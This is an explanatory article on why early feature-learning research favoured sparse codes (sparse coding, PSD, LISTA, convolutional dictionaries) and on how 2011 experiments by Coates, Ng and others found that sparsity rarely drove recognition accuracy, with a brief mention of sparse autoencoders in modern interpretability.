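# Why deep learning moved away from sparse representations, and why they have returned for interpretability and control

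## What are sparse and dense representations?

In machine learning, a representation (or code) is the list of numbers that encodes an input at some stage of a model's processing. A representation is sparse if only a few of those numbers are non-zero for any one input, and dense if most of them are. Between about 2006 and 2011, sparse codes were a leading way to learn useful descriptions of images and sounds from raw data. Deep networks with dense representations then overtook them. Researchers have since taken up sparse codes again, but now to interpret, and sometimes steer, models whose own representations are dense.

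### Three ways to describe a soup

Suppose a kitchen stocks 1,000 ingredients, and someone wants to record what is in a bowl of soup. They could write a row of 1,000 numbers, giving the grams of each ingredient. Each position in the row is a unit, the number in that position is its activation, and the whole row is the representation. The soup might contain only ten of the ingredients, so most of the numbers are zero and the representation is sparse.

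The kitchen could instead send the soup to a laboratory and get back forty measurements, such as water, fat, protein and sodium. Nearly all forty are non-zero for nearly every dish, so the lab report is a dense representation. Or the kitchen could record which of the 1,000 dishes on a menu the soup is, using a row of 1,000 units in which the soup's unit is 1 and the rest are 0. This is a one-hot code, which neuroscientists call a local code.

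A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "contains garlic". In the ingredient list, a single unit represents that feature. No single number in the lab report does, but each added gram of garlic shifts the forty measurements in fixed proportions, so garlic corresponds to a direction in the space of measurements. Researchers usually think of features inside neural networks in the same way. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are commonly thought to represent features as directions, and to represent many more features than they have neurons.

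"Sparse" has no agreed cut-off. For units that are only on or off, Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, measure it by the average fraction of active units, which runs from near zero to about one half. Above one half, swapping "on" and "off" brings the fraction back down without losing information. The psychologist Daniel Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, separates population sparseness, where few units are on for a given input, from lifetime sparseness, where a given unit is on for few inputs. If each unit stands for an ingredient, every dish can turn on only a few units even though the salt unit is on for almost every dish. Graham adds that a code is sparse only for some set of inputs, so a list of ingredients that suits soups would do badly on random mixtures of everything in the store.

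### What each kind of code gains and loses

The number of patterns that 1,000 on-off units can represent depends on how many can be on at once. A one-hot code, with exactly one unit on, has 1,000 patterns and carries about 10 bits. A code with exactly ten units on has about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns, the number of ways to choose ten units from 1,000, and carries about 78 bits. With no restriction, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or roughly 10³⁰¹, and the code carries 1,000 bits.

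Ten active units give far more patterns than any dataset has examples, so most of the extra patterns a dense code allows go unused. Foldiak and Endres make the same point about brains, noting that only about 40 on/off neurons could give every moment in a lifetime its own pattern.

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) compares how many regions of the input space different methods can distinguish with a given number of parameters. Clustering and other one-hot methods need about N parameters to distinguish N regions. With the same number of parameters, sparse and dense codes can distinguish up to about 2ᵏ regions, where k is the number of non-zero units, because each unit helps describe many different inputs. In the kitchen example, a diner who has an allergic reaction to dish 17 can't tell from the menu numbers whether dish 18 is safe, but the ingredient lists might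 show that both contain peanuts.

Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, set out the wider trade-offs in a table. Here it is with the pattern counts for 1,000 units in place of his entries for capacity:

| | One-hot (local) | Sparse | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns | 1,000 | about 2.6 × 10²³ (ten active) | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Associations a simple memory can store | limited | high | low |
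| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation to new inputs | none | good | good |
| Interference between items | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of failed units | none | high | very high |
| Items it can show at once | unlimited | several | one |

The row on interference follows from counting the active units that patterns share. Two random patterns with ten of 1,000 units on have no active units in common about 90 per cent of the time, while two random dense patterns share about 250. When a simple network learns to link a pattern to an output, it changes the connections of the active units, so with sparse patterns, learning a new link usually doesn't affect the old ones. Sparse inputs also make it more likely that a single layer of weights is enough, because a weighted sum and a cut-off can then separate more of the possible groupings of inputs.

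Some parts of the table have held up better than others. Földiák was writing about brains and about networks with one trained layer, and he judged supervised training of multilayer networks to be prohibitively slow and to need too much labelled data. That was reasonable in 2002, but deep learning later overturned this judgement more than any of his others.

The "good" rating for sparse codes under generalisation is also open to dispute. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that sparse coding has trade-offs, the most troubling of which is a lower capacity to generalise. The overlap figures suggest why. Patterns that share no units cannot interfere with each other, but what is learned about one cannot carry over to another either. Whether a sparse code generalises therefore depends on which inputs overlap. Földiák imagines one code that gives each item a random handful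 of units, and another in which every unit stands for a real property of the item. The two can be equally sparse, but only the second has meaningful units and gives similar items similar patterns.

### The sparse coding objective

Suppose we want to work out a soup's ingredients from a lab report of forty measurements. Each ingredient has its own profile of forty numbers, and the soup's profile is roughly the sum of its ingredients' profiles, weighted by amount. The collection of ingredient profiles is called a dictionary, and each profile in it is an atom. If the dictionary has 1,000 atoms, it is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the data has dimensions. Many different mixtures will then match the same report, and sparse coding searches for one that uses few ingredients.

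In the form that Bengio and colleagues give, the code for an input x is the h that minimises

‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here W is the dictionary, with one atom per column, and Wh is the reconstruction, the sum of the atoms weighted by the entries of the code h. The term ‖x − Wh‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. The term ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm, |h₁| + |h₂| + …, the sum of the absolute values in the code. The constant λ sets how much weight the L1 norm gets relative to the reconstruction error. At λ = 0 only the reconstruction error matters, and a large enough λ makes every entry of the code zero.

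Usually the dictionary W is unknown too, and the algorithm has to learn it from many examples. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, which alternates between improving the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. This approach needs a limit on the length of each atom. Otherwise the optimiser could shrink the L1 penalty towards zero by making the atoms longer and the code values smaller, without making the code any sparser.

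The L1 penalty is a substitute for limiting L0, the number of non-zero entries in the code. Minimising L0 directly is NP-hard, as Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) note in *Rectified LpJEPA*, so nobody knows a fast method for the general case. Brute force is impractical because there are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten atoms from 1,000, the same variety that makes sparse codes expressive. L1 is the closest convex approximation to L0 on a bounded range. Using it makes the whole objective convex when W is fixed, so step-by-step descent can reach the best value without getting stuck in a worse local minimum.

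A case with one atom of length 1 shows why L1 produces exact zeros. Let b be how strongly the input matches the atom, so that the task is to minimise (b − h)² + λ|h|, and set λ = 2. A match of 3 gives h = 2, and a match of 0.8 gives h = 0. With a squared penalty, λh², the answers would be 1 and about 0.27. Neither is zero, because the slope of the squared penalty shrinks to zero as h does, while the slope of L1 stays constant for positive h. But L1 penalises size as well as number, so it also reduces the strong match to 2 when it should be 3.

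The rule at work in that example is the soft threshold:

S_α(x) = sign(x) · max(|x| − α, 0)

with α = λ/2 in this case. Where codes cannot be negative, only the upper branch remains, max(0, x − α), and the same name covers it. Buchanan and colleagues point out how close this is to ReLU, the function that many deep networks apply to each unit:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

With many overlapping atoms, one pass of thresholding no longer solves the objective. Tinned tomatoes and tomato paste have similar lab profiles, so a procedure that checked each against the report separately would give both nonzero entries. Full sparse coding makes them compete. Once tinned tomatoes account for the measurements, the paste has nothing left to account for, so its entry drops to zero. Bengio and colleagues call this explaining away and consider it a strength of the method, but it requires a new optimisation for every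 input. A faster encoder (the procedure that turns an input into its code, given a dictionary) gives up some of that competition.

The L1 term also matters for interpreting the code. If we rotate the code and rotate the dictionary to compensate, Wh stays the same, so reconstruction error does not depend on the choice of axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the coordinates of a dense code that only reconstructs well therefore need not correspond to stable concepts, and that sparsity removes much of the freedom to rotate the code. For example, the code (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but an L1 norm of 1.41. The penalty therefore favors particular axes, which are candidates for features.

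### Edges from photographs

The best-known early demonstration came from neuroscience. Many cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to a short edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tested whether requiring a sparse code was enough to produce such responses. They trained 192 atoms on about 400,000 presentations of 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest, using an objective like the one above. Their main run used log(1 + x²) as the penalty, and |x| gave similar results.

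The vast majority of the atoms became small, oriented, edge-like patterns with proportions reasonably close to those of the cells, even though the photographs had no labels and nothing in the objective referred to edges. Principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble those of any known cell. When Olshausen and Field tested their method on artificial images built from known sparse components, it recovered those components.

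The main run had fewer atoms than pixels, though the method allows more. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the overcomplete case, where atoms outnumber pixels, in detail in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

This was strong evidence that requiring sparseness can uncover structure in data without supervision. The experiment did not test recognition, because it involved no classification. It also did not prove that a network needs an explicit sparseness penalty to find edges. Graham notes that early convolutional networks, which learned their image filters from labelled examples, tended to arrive at similar filters. He reads this as a sign that efficient learning leads to sparseness anyway, but one could equally conclude that the penalty is unnecessary.

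### Four things called "sparse"

So far we have discussed sparse activations, where the representation has zeros in different places for different inputs. The word "sparse" has at least three other uses in current AI.

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's connection weights are zero, and the same weights are zero for every input. It is separate from activation sparsity, because a network with all its connections can produce mostly zero activations, and one with few connections can still have most of its units active. Some researchers train networks with few connections because they hope to trace how they work.

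With sparse attention, a transformer compares only some parts of a text with one another. Standard attention compares every position with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) lists sparse attention among the more efficient variants researchers have developed in response.

Expert routing divides parts of a network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 128 experts in each layer, and found activation sparsity within the experts comparable to that of models without routing. Engineers often call models without routing "dense", whether or not their representations are dense.

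### Two claims for sparse codes

Advocates of sparse representations have claimed that a model that describes each input with a few active units should learn from fewer examples or make fewer mistakes. They reason that only a small fraction of the possible factors matters for any one observation, which Bengio and colleagues list among their general assumptions about the world.

Advocates also claim that sparse codes help people understand and control models, because a person can inspect the code one unit at a time and perhaps change the model's behaviour by turning a unit up or down. This is the hope behind *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applies dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Olshausen and Field had treated neurons as the sparse factors that explain images, whereas *Scaling Monosemanticity* treats the model's neurons as the data and looks for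 sparse features that explain them.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) report a common assumption that forcing a model to be sparse during training makes it easier to interpret but less accurate. Either effect could occur without the other, and they dispute that the two goals conflict.

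## Why did early feature-learning researchers want sparse codes?

Most image-recognition systems of the mid-2000s relied on features that people had designed by hand. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations*, Lee (2010) describes experts spending weeks, months or even years tuning such features, which then didn't carry over to other kinds of data. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every part of an image, learned their features instead, and already did so well when labels were plentiful. In *Deep Learning*, the slides for a 2008 talk, Yann LeCun reports that such a network had an error rate of 7.8 per cent on a large set of toy photographs, compared with 43.3 per cent for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time.

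With few labels, however, networks did better when their filters came from unsupervised training. Caltech-101 contains photographs in 101 object categories, and researchers usually trained on 30 images from each. LeCun's purely supervised convolutional network got 20 per cent of the test images right, while a network with the same layout but filters from unsupervised training got 54 per cent. In *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Vision*, a talk from about 2011, LeCun gave a higher figure of 29 per cent for the supervised network, but this was still less than half the 64.6 per cent that a system with hand-designed features had reached.

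The obvious explanation seemed to be that the networks had too many parameters for the amount of labelled data. A typical two-layer network from LeCun's group had about 337,000 filter weights, but there were only about 3,000 labelled examples, 30 from each of 101 categories. Labelling took human labour, as Lee points out, while unlabelled images were easy to get. So researchers tried to learn the filters from unlabelled images and use the labels only to train a simple classifier on top. This required a training objective that didn't use labels, and sparse coding provided one.

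### The reasons for sparsity

LeCun's main argument in 2008 was about how a model can learn anything from unlabelled data. A model that turns an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it can reach zero error by copying its input. It then reconstructs random static just as accurately as photographs, without having learned anything about either. To prevent this, training has to make the model bad at reconstructing inputs unlike the data. One way is to generate such inputs and penalise the model for reconstructing them well, but in high dimensions there are far too many to cover.

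LeCun proposed limiting how much information the code can hold. In his smallest example, the code is a single bit, so the model can reconstruct only two inputs perfectly. A sparse code sets a looser limit of the same kind. If only a few of the dictionary's atoms can be active, they have to suit the training images, and the model reconstructs other inputs poorly without having to see them during training.

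Sparsity is only one way to limit the information in a code, and LeCun notes that a short, binary or noisy code would also work. The case for sparsity also depends on wanting codes with many dimensions, which make categories easier to separate, according to the project page of LeCun's group at the Courant Institute. A sparse code can have many dimensions and still hold limited information.

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, likewise expected that features in a high-dimensional space would more likely be linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum and a cut-off can tell the classes apart. Suppose a code has one unit for each of two properties, and a label applies when exactly one property is present. No weighted sum of the two units can pick out those cases with a cut-off. But if a third unit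 turns on exactly when both properties are present, the first unit plus the second minus twice the third equals 1 when the label applies and 0 otherwise. A longer code is more likely to contain such a unit.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also expected sparse features to be more robust to noise. Lee's reason was that the code is a nonlinear function of the input, because weak responses go to zero. He thought this would help when the unlabelled images came from a different source than the labelled ones. This argument is only partly right. In a later talk, LeCun listed instability as a defect of exact sparse coding, since a small change in the input can cause a large change in the best code. If two atoms are nearly alike, a slight disturbance can switch the code from one to the other.

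Neuroscience gave researchers another reason to want sparse codes. Edge-like atoms resembled cells in the visual cortex, and Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, suggested that sparse activity could benefit an animal in several ways, including greater memory capacity and lower energy use. Energy use mattered little for an image classifier in 2008. The resemblance to cortex was a good reason to try sparse coding, but it was not direct evidence that the codes would improve recognition.

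Interpretability was a very small part of why early feature-learning researchers wanted sparse codes. Lee remarks in passing that the atoms and coefficients are "often easy to interpret", as a by-product of capturing salient patterns. Olshausen and Field say that sparse codes are easier to read out, but they mean by later stages of processing in the brain. Researchers printed pictures of their filters, but they seem to have done so mostly to check that training had found sensible patterns. They judged the codes by recognition accuracy.

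### Predictive Sparse Decomposition

The practical obstacle was speed, since exact sparse coding has to repeat its optimisation for patches all over an image. In the Caltech-101 experiments of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, each image had 128 × 128 positions, so exact coding meant more than 16,000 optimisations per image. Their method, Predictive Sparse Decomposition (PSD), trains a fast encoder to guess the result. The encoder is

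F(x) = g · tanh(Vx + d)

where V is a matrix of filters, d is a constant added to each response, tanh squashes each result into the range −1 to 1, and g rescales each unit separately. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ + α‖h − F(x)‖²

The first two are the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty. The third penalises the distance between the code h and the encoder's prediction. For each training patch, the algorithm goes through these steps:

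1. Compute F(x) and use it as the starting value of h.
2. Keep the dictionary and encoder fixed, and adjust h by gradient descent to minimise the loss.
3. Keep h fixed, and take one small gradient step on the dictionary and the encoder, so that Wh moves towards x and F(x) moves towards h. Then rescale every atom to length 1.

After training, the system skips the slow second step and uses F(x) itself as the code. Computing F(x) takes a single matrix multiplication plus the tanh.

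The constant α controls how much the encoder influences the codes during training. In the earlier example of a single atom, with a match of 3 and λ = 2, ordinary sparse coding gives h = 2. If the encoder currently predicts 1, then with α = 1 the best code is 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, and the encoder's next update moves its prediction towards 1.5. With α = 9 the best code is 1.1.

At α = 0, the prediction has no effect on the code, so the method is similar to Olshausen and Field's, with an encoder trained separately to imitate the resulting codes. As α goes to infinity, the code h has to equal the prediction F(x), and the model becomes an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input from an internal code) with a sparsity penalty on that code. Modern sparse autoencoders have much the same form. At values of α in between, the code has to be sparse, accurate and predictable at once.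 When several codes would reconstruct a patch about equally well, training favours those the encoder can predict, and the dictionary adapts to them.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1 in all their reported experiments. They found that the autoencoder limit also gave good codes when the code was about as long as the input, but intermediate values of α gave better features when the code was much longer. Training the encoder afterwards, as at α = 0, gave similar recognition accuracy but took considerably longer and usually produced less sparse codes.

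### How well PSD worked

For codes with 64 units, the PSD encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, an exact sparse coding algorithm, and more than 800 times faster at the sparsity level that gave the best recognition. The accuracy test used 64 filters of 9 × 9 pixels in a simple pipeline that took absolute values, averaged them over small regions, and trained a linear classifier. With 30 images per category, PSD reached 53 per cent accuracy on Caltech-101. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report that PSD did better than exact coding at matched sparsity, but they treat differences within one point as insignificant, so the safe conclusion is that the faster method did not reduce accuracy.

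That is odd, because the encoder didn't approximate the exact codes very well. On natural image patches, the signal-to-noise ratio between the exact codes and PSD's predictions was only 3.1 decibels, so the error had about half the variance of the codes themselves. The encoder also didn't produce exact zeros. In a comparison of learned representations on handwritten digits, PSD's had the worst reconstruction error but the best recognition accuracy. So closeness to the optimal sparse code wasn't what made these features useful. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng later took this further by testing the dictionary and the encoder separately.

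The approximation may even have made the codes more stable. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues coded 784 patches in each of 400 video frames and counted how often units changed between negative, zero and positive from one frame to the next. For a fair comparison, they set PSD's smallest outputs to zero until only about 4 per cent of units were active, as in the exact codes. PSD's units changed state less often than those in the exact codes. This fits LeCun's complaint about instability, because a smooth encoder can't jump between similar atoms as an exact optimiser can.

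A single layer of PSD mostly finds edges, so LeCun's group stacked layers to get more complex features. They trained the first layer with PSD, took the absolute values of its encoder's outputs, and trained a second PSD layer on those. They put a supervised classifier on top and could then fine-tune the whole network with backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting all layers from labelled examples.

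*Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) reports how much each component contributed on Caltech-101. The right-hand column shows the results with absolute values and contrast normalisation added. Contrast normalisation subtracts the local average from each response and divides the result by the local spread.

| Training | Plain tanh network | With absolute values and contrast normalisation |
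| --- | --- | --- |
| Random filters, train only the classifier | 8.8% | 62.9% |
| PSD filters, train only the classifier | 9.1% | 63.7% |
| Random start, train everything on labels | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| PSD start, train everything on labels | 32.0% | 65.5% |

In every row, the right column is more than 30 points higher than the left. Starting from PSD filters adds 0.3 to 2.3 points. In two intermediate designs, PSD filters added 13 and 18 points when only the classifier learned from labels, but fine-tuning reduced those gains to about one point.

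These results undercut researchers' original explanation. The supervised network had done badly mainly because of the operations between its filters, and 30 labels per category were enough once those changed. There was already a hint of this in the 2008 slides, where replacing a sigmoid (a squashing function similar to tanh) with an absolute value raised accuracy from 16 to 51 per cent with one layer of learned sparse filters. In his later talk, LeCun added "or so we thought" to the claim that purely supervised training had too many parameters to learn.

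### Removing the shifted copies

PSD was also inefficient because many of its filters were copies of one another, shifted by a few pixels. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues noticed this in 2008 and suspected it was why accuracy levelled off as they added more filters.

The dictionary contained shifted copies of the same filters because it was trained on isolated patches. An edge can appear anywhere in a patch, so the dictionary needs a separate atom for each position. The recognition system, however, slides every filter across the whole image, which already covers all the positions. The same edge therefore activates a filter at one location and its shifted copies at nearby locations. In the Caltech-101 experiment, 64 filters produced about a million numbers for an image of about 20,000 pixels, and many of those numbers were redundant.

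Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, trained on large image regions instead. In convolutional sparse coding, the reconstruction term becomes

‖x − Σₖ Wₖ ∗ hₖ‖²

In this equation, x is a whole region, Wₖ is one small filter, and hₖ is a map showing where to place copies of that filter and how strongly. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which places the copies and adds them up. The L1 penalty now applies to all the maps together. A single vertical-edge filter can represent vertical edges anywhere in the region, so a shifted duplicate of that filter adds almost nothing. Neighbouring positions also jointly reconstruct the region, whereas patch-based coding would encode the same edge again in each overlapping patch. As in PSD, a fast encoder learns to predict the maps.

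Because the convolutional dictionary didn't need duplicates, it had room for other patterns. Patch-based training rarely found anything but oriented edges, while convolutional training also found corners, crosses, gratings, and spots with contrasting surrounds. The codes could also be very sparse. A related convolutional method reconstructed a face shown on the Courant Institute page from only 40 non-zero coefficients.

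Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues report that the new filters improved results on several recognition and detection tasks. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in 2011 and posted in 2016, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues combined convolutional training with a version of PSD that also used labels. They describe the system's 77 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, as a record. A similar system without convolutional training reached 70.6 per cent on Caltech-101, but a simpler network that learned only from labels, with an L1 penalty on its outputs, came within two points of that.

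### Competition in a fast encoder

In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) wanted a fast encoder that approximated the exact sparse code more closely than PSD's encoder did. They identified two faults in PSD's encoder. Its tanh function is steep around zero, so it has trouble producing values close to zero. It also computes each unit's output independently, so it can't perform explaining away, in which one unit suppresses others that would account for the same part of the input.

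The tinned tomatoes and tomato paste from the soup example show the second fault. Suppose their profiles have length 1 and an overlap of 0.9, and the soup contains 2 units of tinned tomatoes and nothing else. The matches are 2 for the tinned tomatoes and 1.8 for the paste. A one-pass encoder with a threshold of 0.2 reduces these to 1.8 and 1.6, as if the soup contained plenty of both. Coordinate descent, an exact method that changes one entry at a time, first sets the tinned tomatoes to 1.8. It then subtracts their contribution to the paste's match, 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which leaves 0.18. This is below the threshold, so it sets the paste to zero.

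Another exact method, ISTA (the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm), updates all the entries together. It repeats the step

h ← S_θ(Ax + Mh)

where S_θ is the soft threshold, A measures how well the input matches each atom, and M lets active units suppress others with overlapping atoms. Ordinary ISTA calculates A and M from the dictionary. Even an accelerated version, called FISTA, can need several dozen rounds to give accurate codes.

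Gregor and LeCun stopped the procedure after a few rounds and treated those rounds as the layers of a neural network. They computed exact codes for many training patches, then used backpropagation to adjust A, M and the thresholds until the network's output was as close as possible to those codes. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA, and built a learned version of coordinate descent in the same way. So few rounds can be enough because both networks only have to be accurate on inputs like the training data.

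With 100 atoms, one round of LISTA was as accurate as 18 rounds of FISTA, and with 400 atoms it matched 35. Learned coordinate descent needed about five steps where the ordinary version needed 100. Gregor and LeCun then trained a classifier on codes for overlapping patches of handwritten digits:

| Encoder | Relative computing time | Error in predicting the exact code | Digits misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
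| One learned pass, no competition | 1 | 0.70 | 1.66% |
| Ordinary coordinate descent, 10 steps | 2.1 | 2.75 | 1.58% |
| Learned coordinate descent, 10 steps | 2.1 | 0.22 | 1.42% |
| Exact coding | 37.25 | 0 | 1.33% |

The learned encoder took about one-eighteenth of the time of exact coding and came within 0.1 points of it, a difference Gregor and LeCun consider insignificant. Competition did help here, but only by about a quarter of a point over the single pass. A better approximation again did not guarantee better recognition, since ten steps of ordinary coordinate descent predicted the exact code much less accurately than the single learned pass but led to slightly fewer mistakes.

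### Faces and cats from YouTube

Most of these methods found edges, strokes or other simple patterns. Le, Ranzato and colleagues suspected that researchers had failed to learn features for whole objects because their networks and datasets were too small (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total.

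Le and colleagues call the network a sparse autoencoder, but its penalty differs from plain L1. Each pooling unit takes a group of neighbouring filter responses and outputs the square root of the sum of their squares. The objective adds the reconstruction error and, with a small weight, the outputs of the pooling units. Before weighting, responses of 3 and 4 add about 5 to the penalty if they are in the same group, and about 7 if they are in different groups. The penalty therefore favours few active groups but allows many active filters within a group. Filters in a group tend to become similar, so the pooling unit keeps responding when a pattern shifts or changes slightly.

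Le and colleagues searched the trained network for single units that could detect faces. They used 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces, so always answering "no face" would score 64.8 per cent. The best unit scored 81.7 per cent. They chose this unit and its cut-off using the test images, which inflates its score, but they chose the simpler alternatives the same way. The best of 100,000 linear filters scored 74 per cent, and the best unit in an untrained copy of the network scored 67 per cent. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training set, the best unit's score fell to 72.5 per cent, which is good evidence that the network had learned about faces from the videos.

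Another unit responded to cat faces and scored 74.8 per cent, again against a baseline of 64.8, and a third responded to human bodies. These units were selective but not reliable detectors. The face unit tended to give positive values for faces and negative values for other images, whereas a unit in a strictly sparse code would be inactive most of the time. The experiment can't show how much the sparsity penalty contributed, because the network was also deep, used pooling and contrast normalisation, and was trained on a very large dataset.

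Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network, or perhaps a baby, could learn to group faces together without labels, and whether the features a network learned this way helped with recognition. To test the features, they continued training the network on labelled pictures from ImageNet, which then had about 14 million images in 22,000 categories. The network reached 15.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 9.3 per cent for the best earlier result they knew of. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when they trained it from random weights on the labelled pictures alone, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't need the unsupervised stage.

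## Did sparsity itself improve recognition?

It was also unclear how much sparsity contributed in systems smaller than the YouTube network. Each learned a dictionary, used it to compute codes, pooled the codes over regions of the image and trained a classifier, and any of these steps could have explained a good result. In 2011, researchers at Stanford and at EPFL in Lausanne tested the steps separately and found that recognition rarely needed the sparse optimisation. The Stanford group found that it helped when labels were scarce, and the EPFL group found that it helped when images were very noisy.

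### A clustering method beats two sparse networks

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared several ways of learning features from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their system took random 6 × 6 pixel patches, evened out their brightness and contrast, and then whitened them to remove the correlations between pixels. After learning features from the patches, it computed those features at every position in an image, summed them within each quarter of the image, and gave the totals to a linear classifier.

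Two of the learning methods were sparse networks: a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic network with one layer of hidden units. Another was K-means clustering, which sorts the patches into groups and uses the average patch of each group as an atom. Coates and colleagues tried two encoders with the K-means atoms. The simpler one gave each patch a one-hot code for its nearest atom. The "triangle" encoder instead set each unit to

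max(0, average distance to all atoms − distance to this atom)

so every atom closer than average got a positive value, and roughly half the units were non-zero.

| Features (1,600 atoms or units) | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| K-means, one-hot encoder | 68.6% |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% |
| K-means, triangle encoder | 77.9% |

With 4,000 atoms, the triangle encoder reached 79.6 per cent, better than any earlier published result. With the same clustering method, a code with half its units on scored nine percentage points higher than a one-hot code, which is the sparsest possible.

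The spacing between patches also mattered a lot. Computing features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy by at least three points, and computing them at every fourth pixel lowered it by at least five. A sparse RBM with patches two pixels apart was only about as good as one-hot K-means with patches one pixel apart. This put exact sparse coding at a disadvantage, because it was so slow that researchers often spaced their patches farther apart.

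### Crossing dictionaries with encoders

Earlier comparisons had consistently found sparse coding better than clustering, but they had usually paired each dictionary with its own encoder. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) separated the dictionary from the encoder by building dictionaries of 1,600 atoms in nine ways and trying each with several encoders. Two of the dictionaries involved no learning, one made of random noise and the other of patches picked at random from the training images.

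Some of their methods use orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a code one atom at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the remaining error and stopping at a fixed number. With a limit of one atom, training a dictionary this way is much like K-means clustering. The table gives the main combinations' cross-validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each encoder's settings chosen to maximise accuracy.

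| Dictionary | At most 1 active atom | At most 10 active atoms | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 65.8% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random image patches | 70.1% | 71.6% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse RBM | 69.5% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.8% | 71.5% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 70.8% | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Matching pursuit, 1 atom (clustering) | 71.4% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
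| Matching pursuit, 10 atoms | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

With the sparse coding encoder, results vary by only 2.5 points across dictionaries, excluding the noise dictionary, while results for the clustering dictionary vary by 7.5 points depending on the encoder. Clustering had looked much worse than sparse coding because its encoder used only one atom per input. With a sparse coding encoder, the clustering dictionary did as well as the one sparse coding had learned.

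The soft threshold did about as well as sparse coding in nearly every row, although it only multiplies the patch by the dictionary, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. The encoders with a strict limit on active atoms did worst in every row. Some of that may be due to the greedy search rather than the limit itself, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sparser codes are better.

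On the CIFAR-10 test set, random patches with a soft threshold scored 79.1 per cent, and full sparse coding scored 78.8. The margin of error is about 0.9 points, so this is a tie. But the random-patch system only had to train its threshold before the classifier. The soft threshold also takes so little compute that Coates and Ng could use a larger dictionary. With 6,000 atoms from the clustering method, they reached 81.5 per cent, the best result then known.

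Coates and Ng repeated the comparison on NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys. Sparse coding took more than seven hours on 40 processor cores, and the soft threshold took one hour. With random patches, sparse coding scored 95.0 per cent and the threshold 93.6. They describe the threshold as nearly as good, but sparse coding made about a fifth fewer mistakes. With 58,320 test images, that difference is probably not due to chance.

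### Why random patches were good enough

Coates and Ng suggest that a dictionary only has to roughly cover the space of likely patches, so that every input has a few atoms nearby. Clustering does this directly by placing atoms wherever there are many patches, and a random sample does it too, since common kinds of patches turn up often.

Vinyals, Jia and Darrell (2013), in *Why Size Matters*, put this idea into mathematical form. Suppose we could encode each input by comparing it with every training example. The code would be very informative but far too long to use. A dictionary of c sampled examples gives an approximation, and Vinyals and colleagues show that the error in the resulting similarities between inputs is at most

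O + M c^(−1/4)

where O and M are constants that depend on the data. The second term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many atoms. This would explain why accuracy keeps rising as the dictionary grows but eventually levels off. Vinyals and colleagues had no proof that smaller errors in the similarities lead to better classification, though their predicted curves had about the right shape on CIFAR-10 and on a speech dataset. If they are right, the atoms work as reference points for comparison, and they don't need to be meaningful parts of an image.

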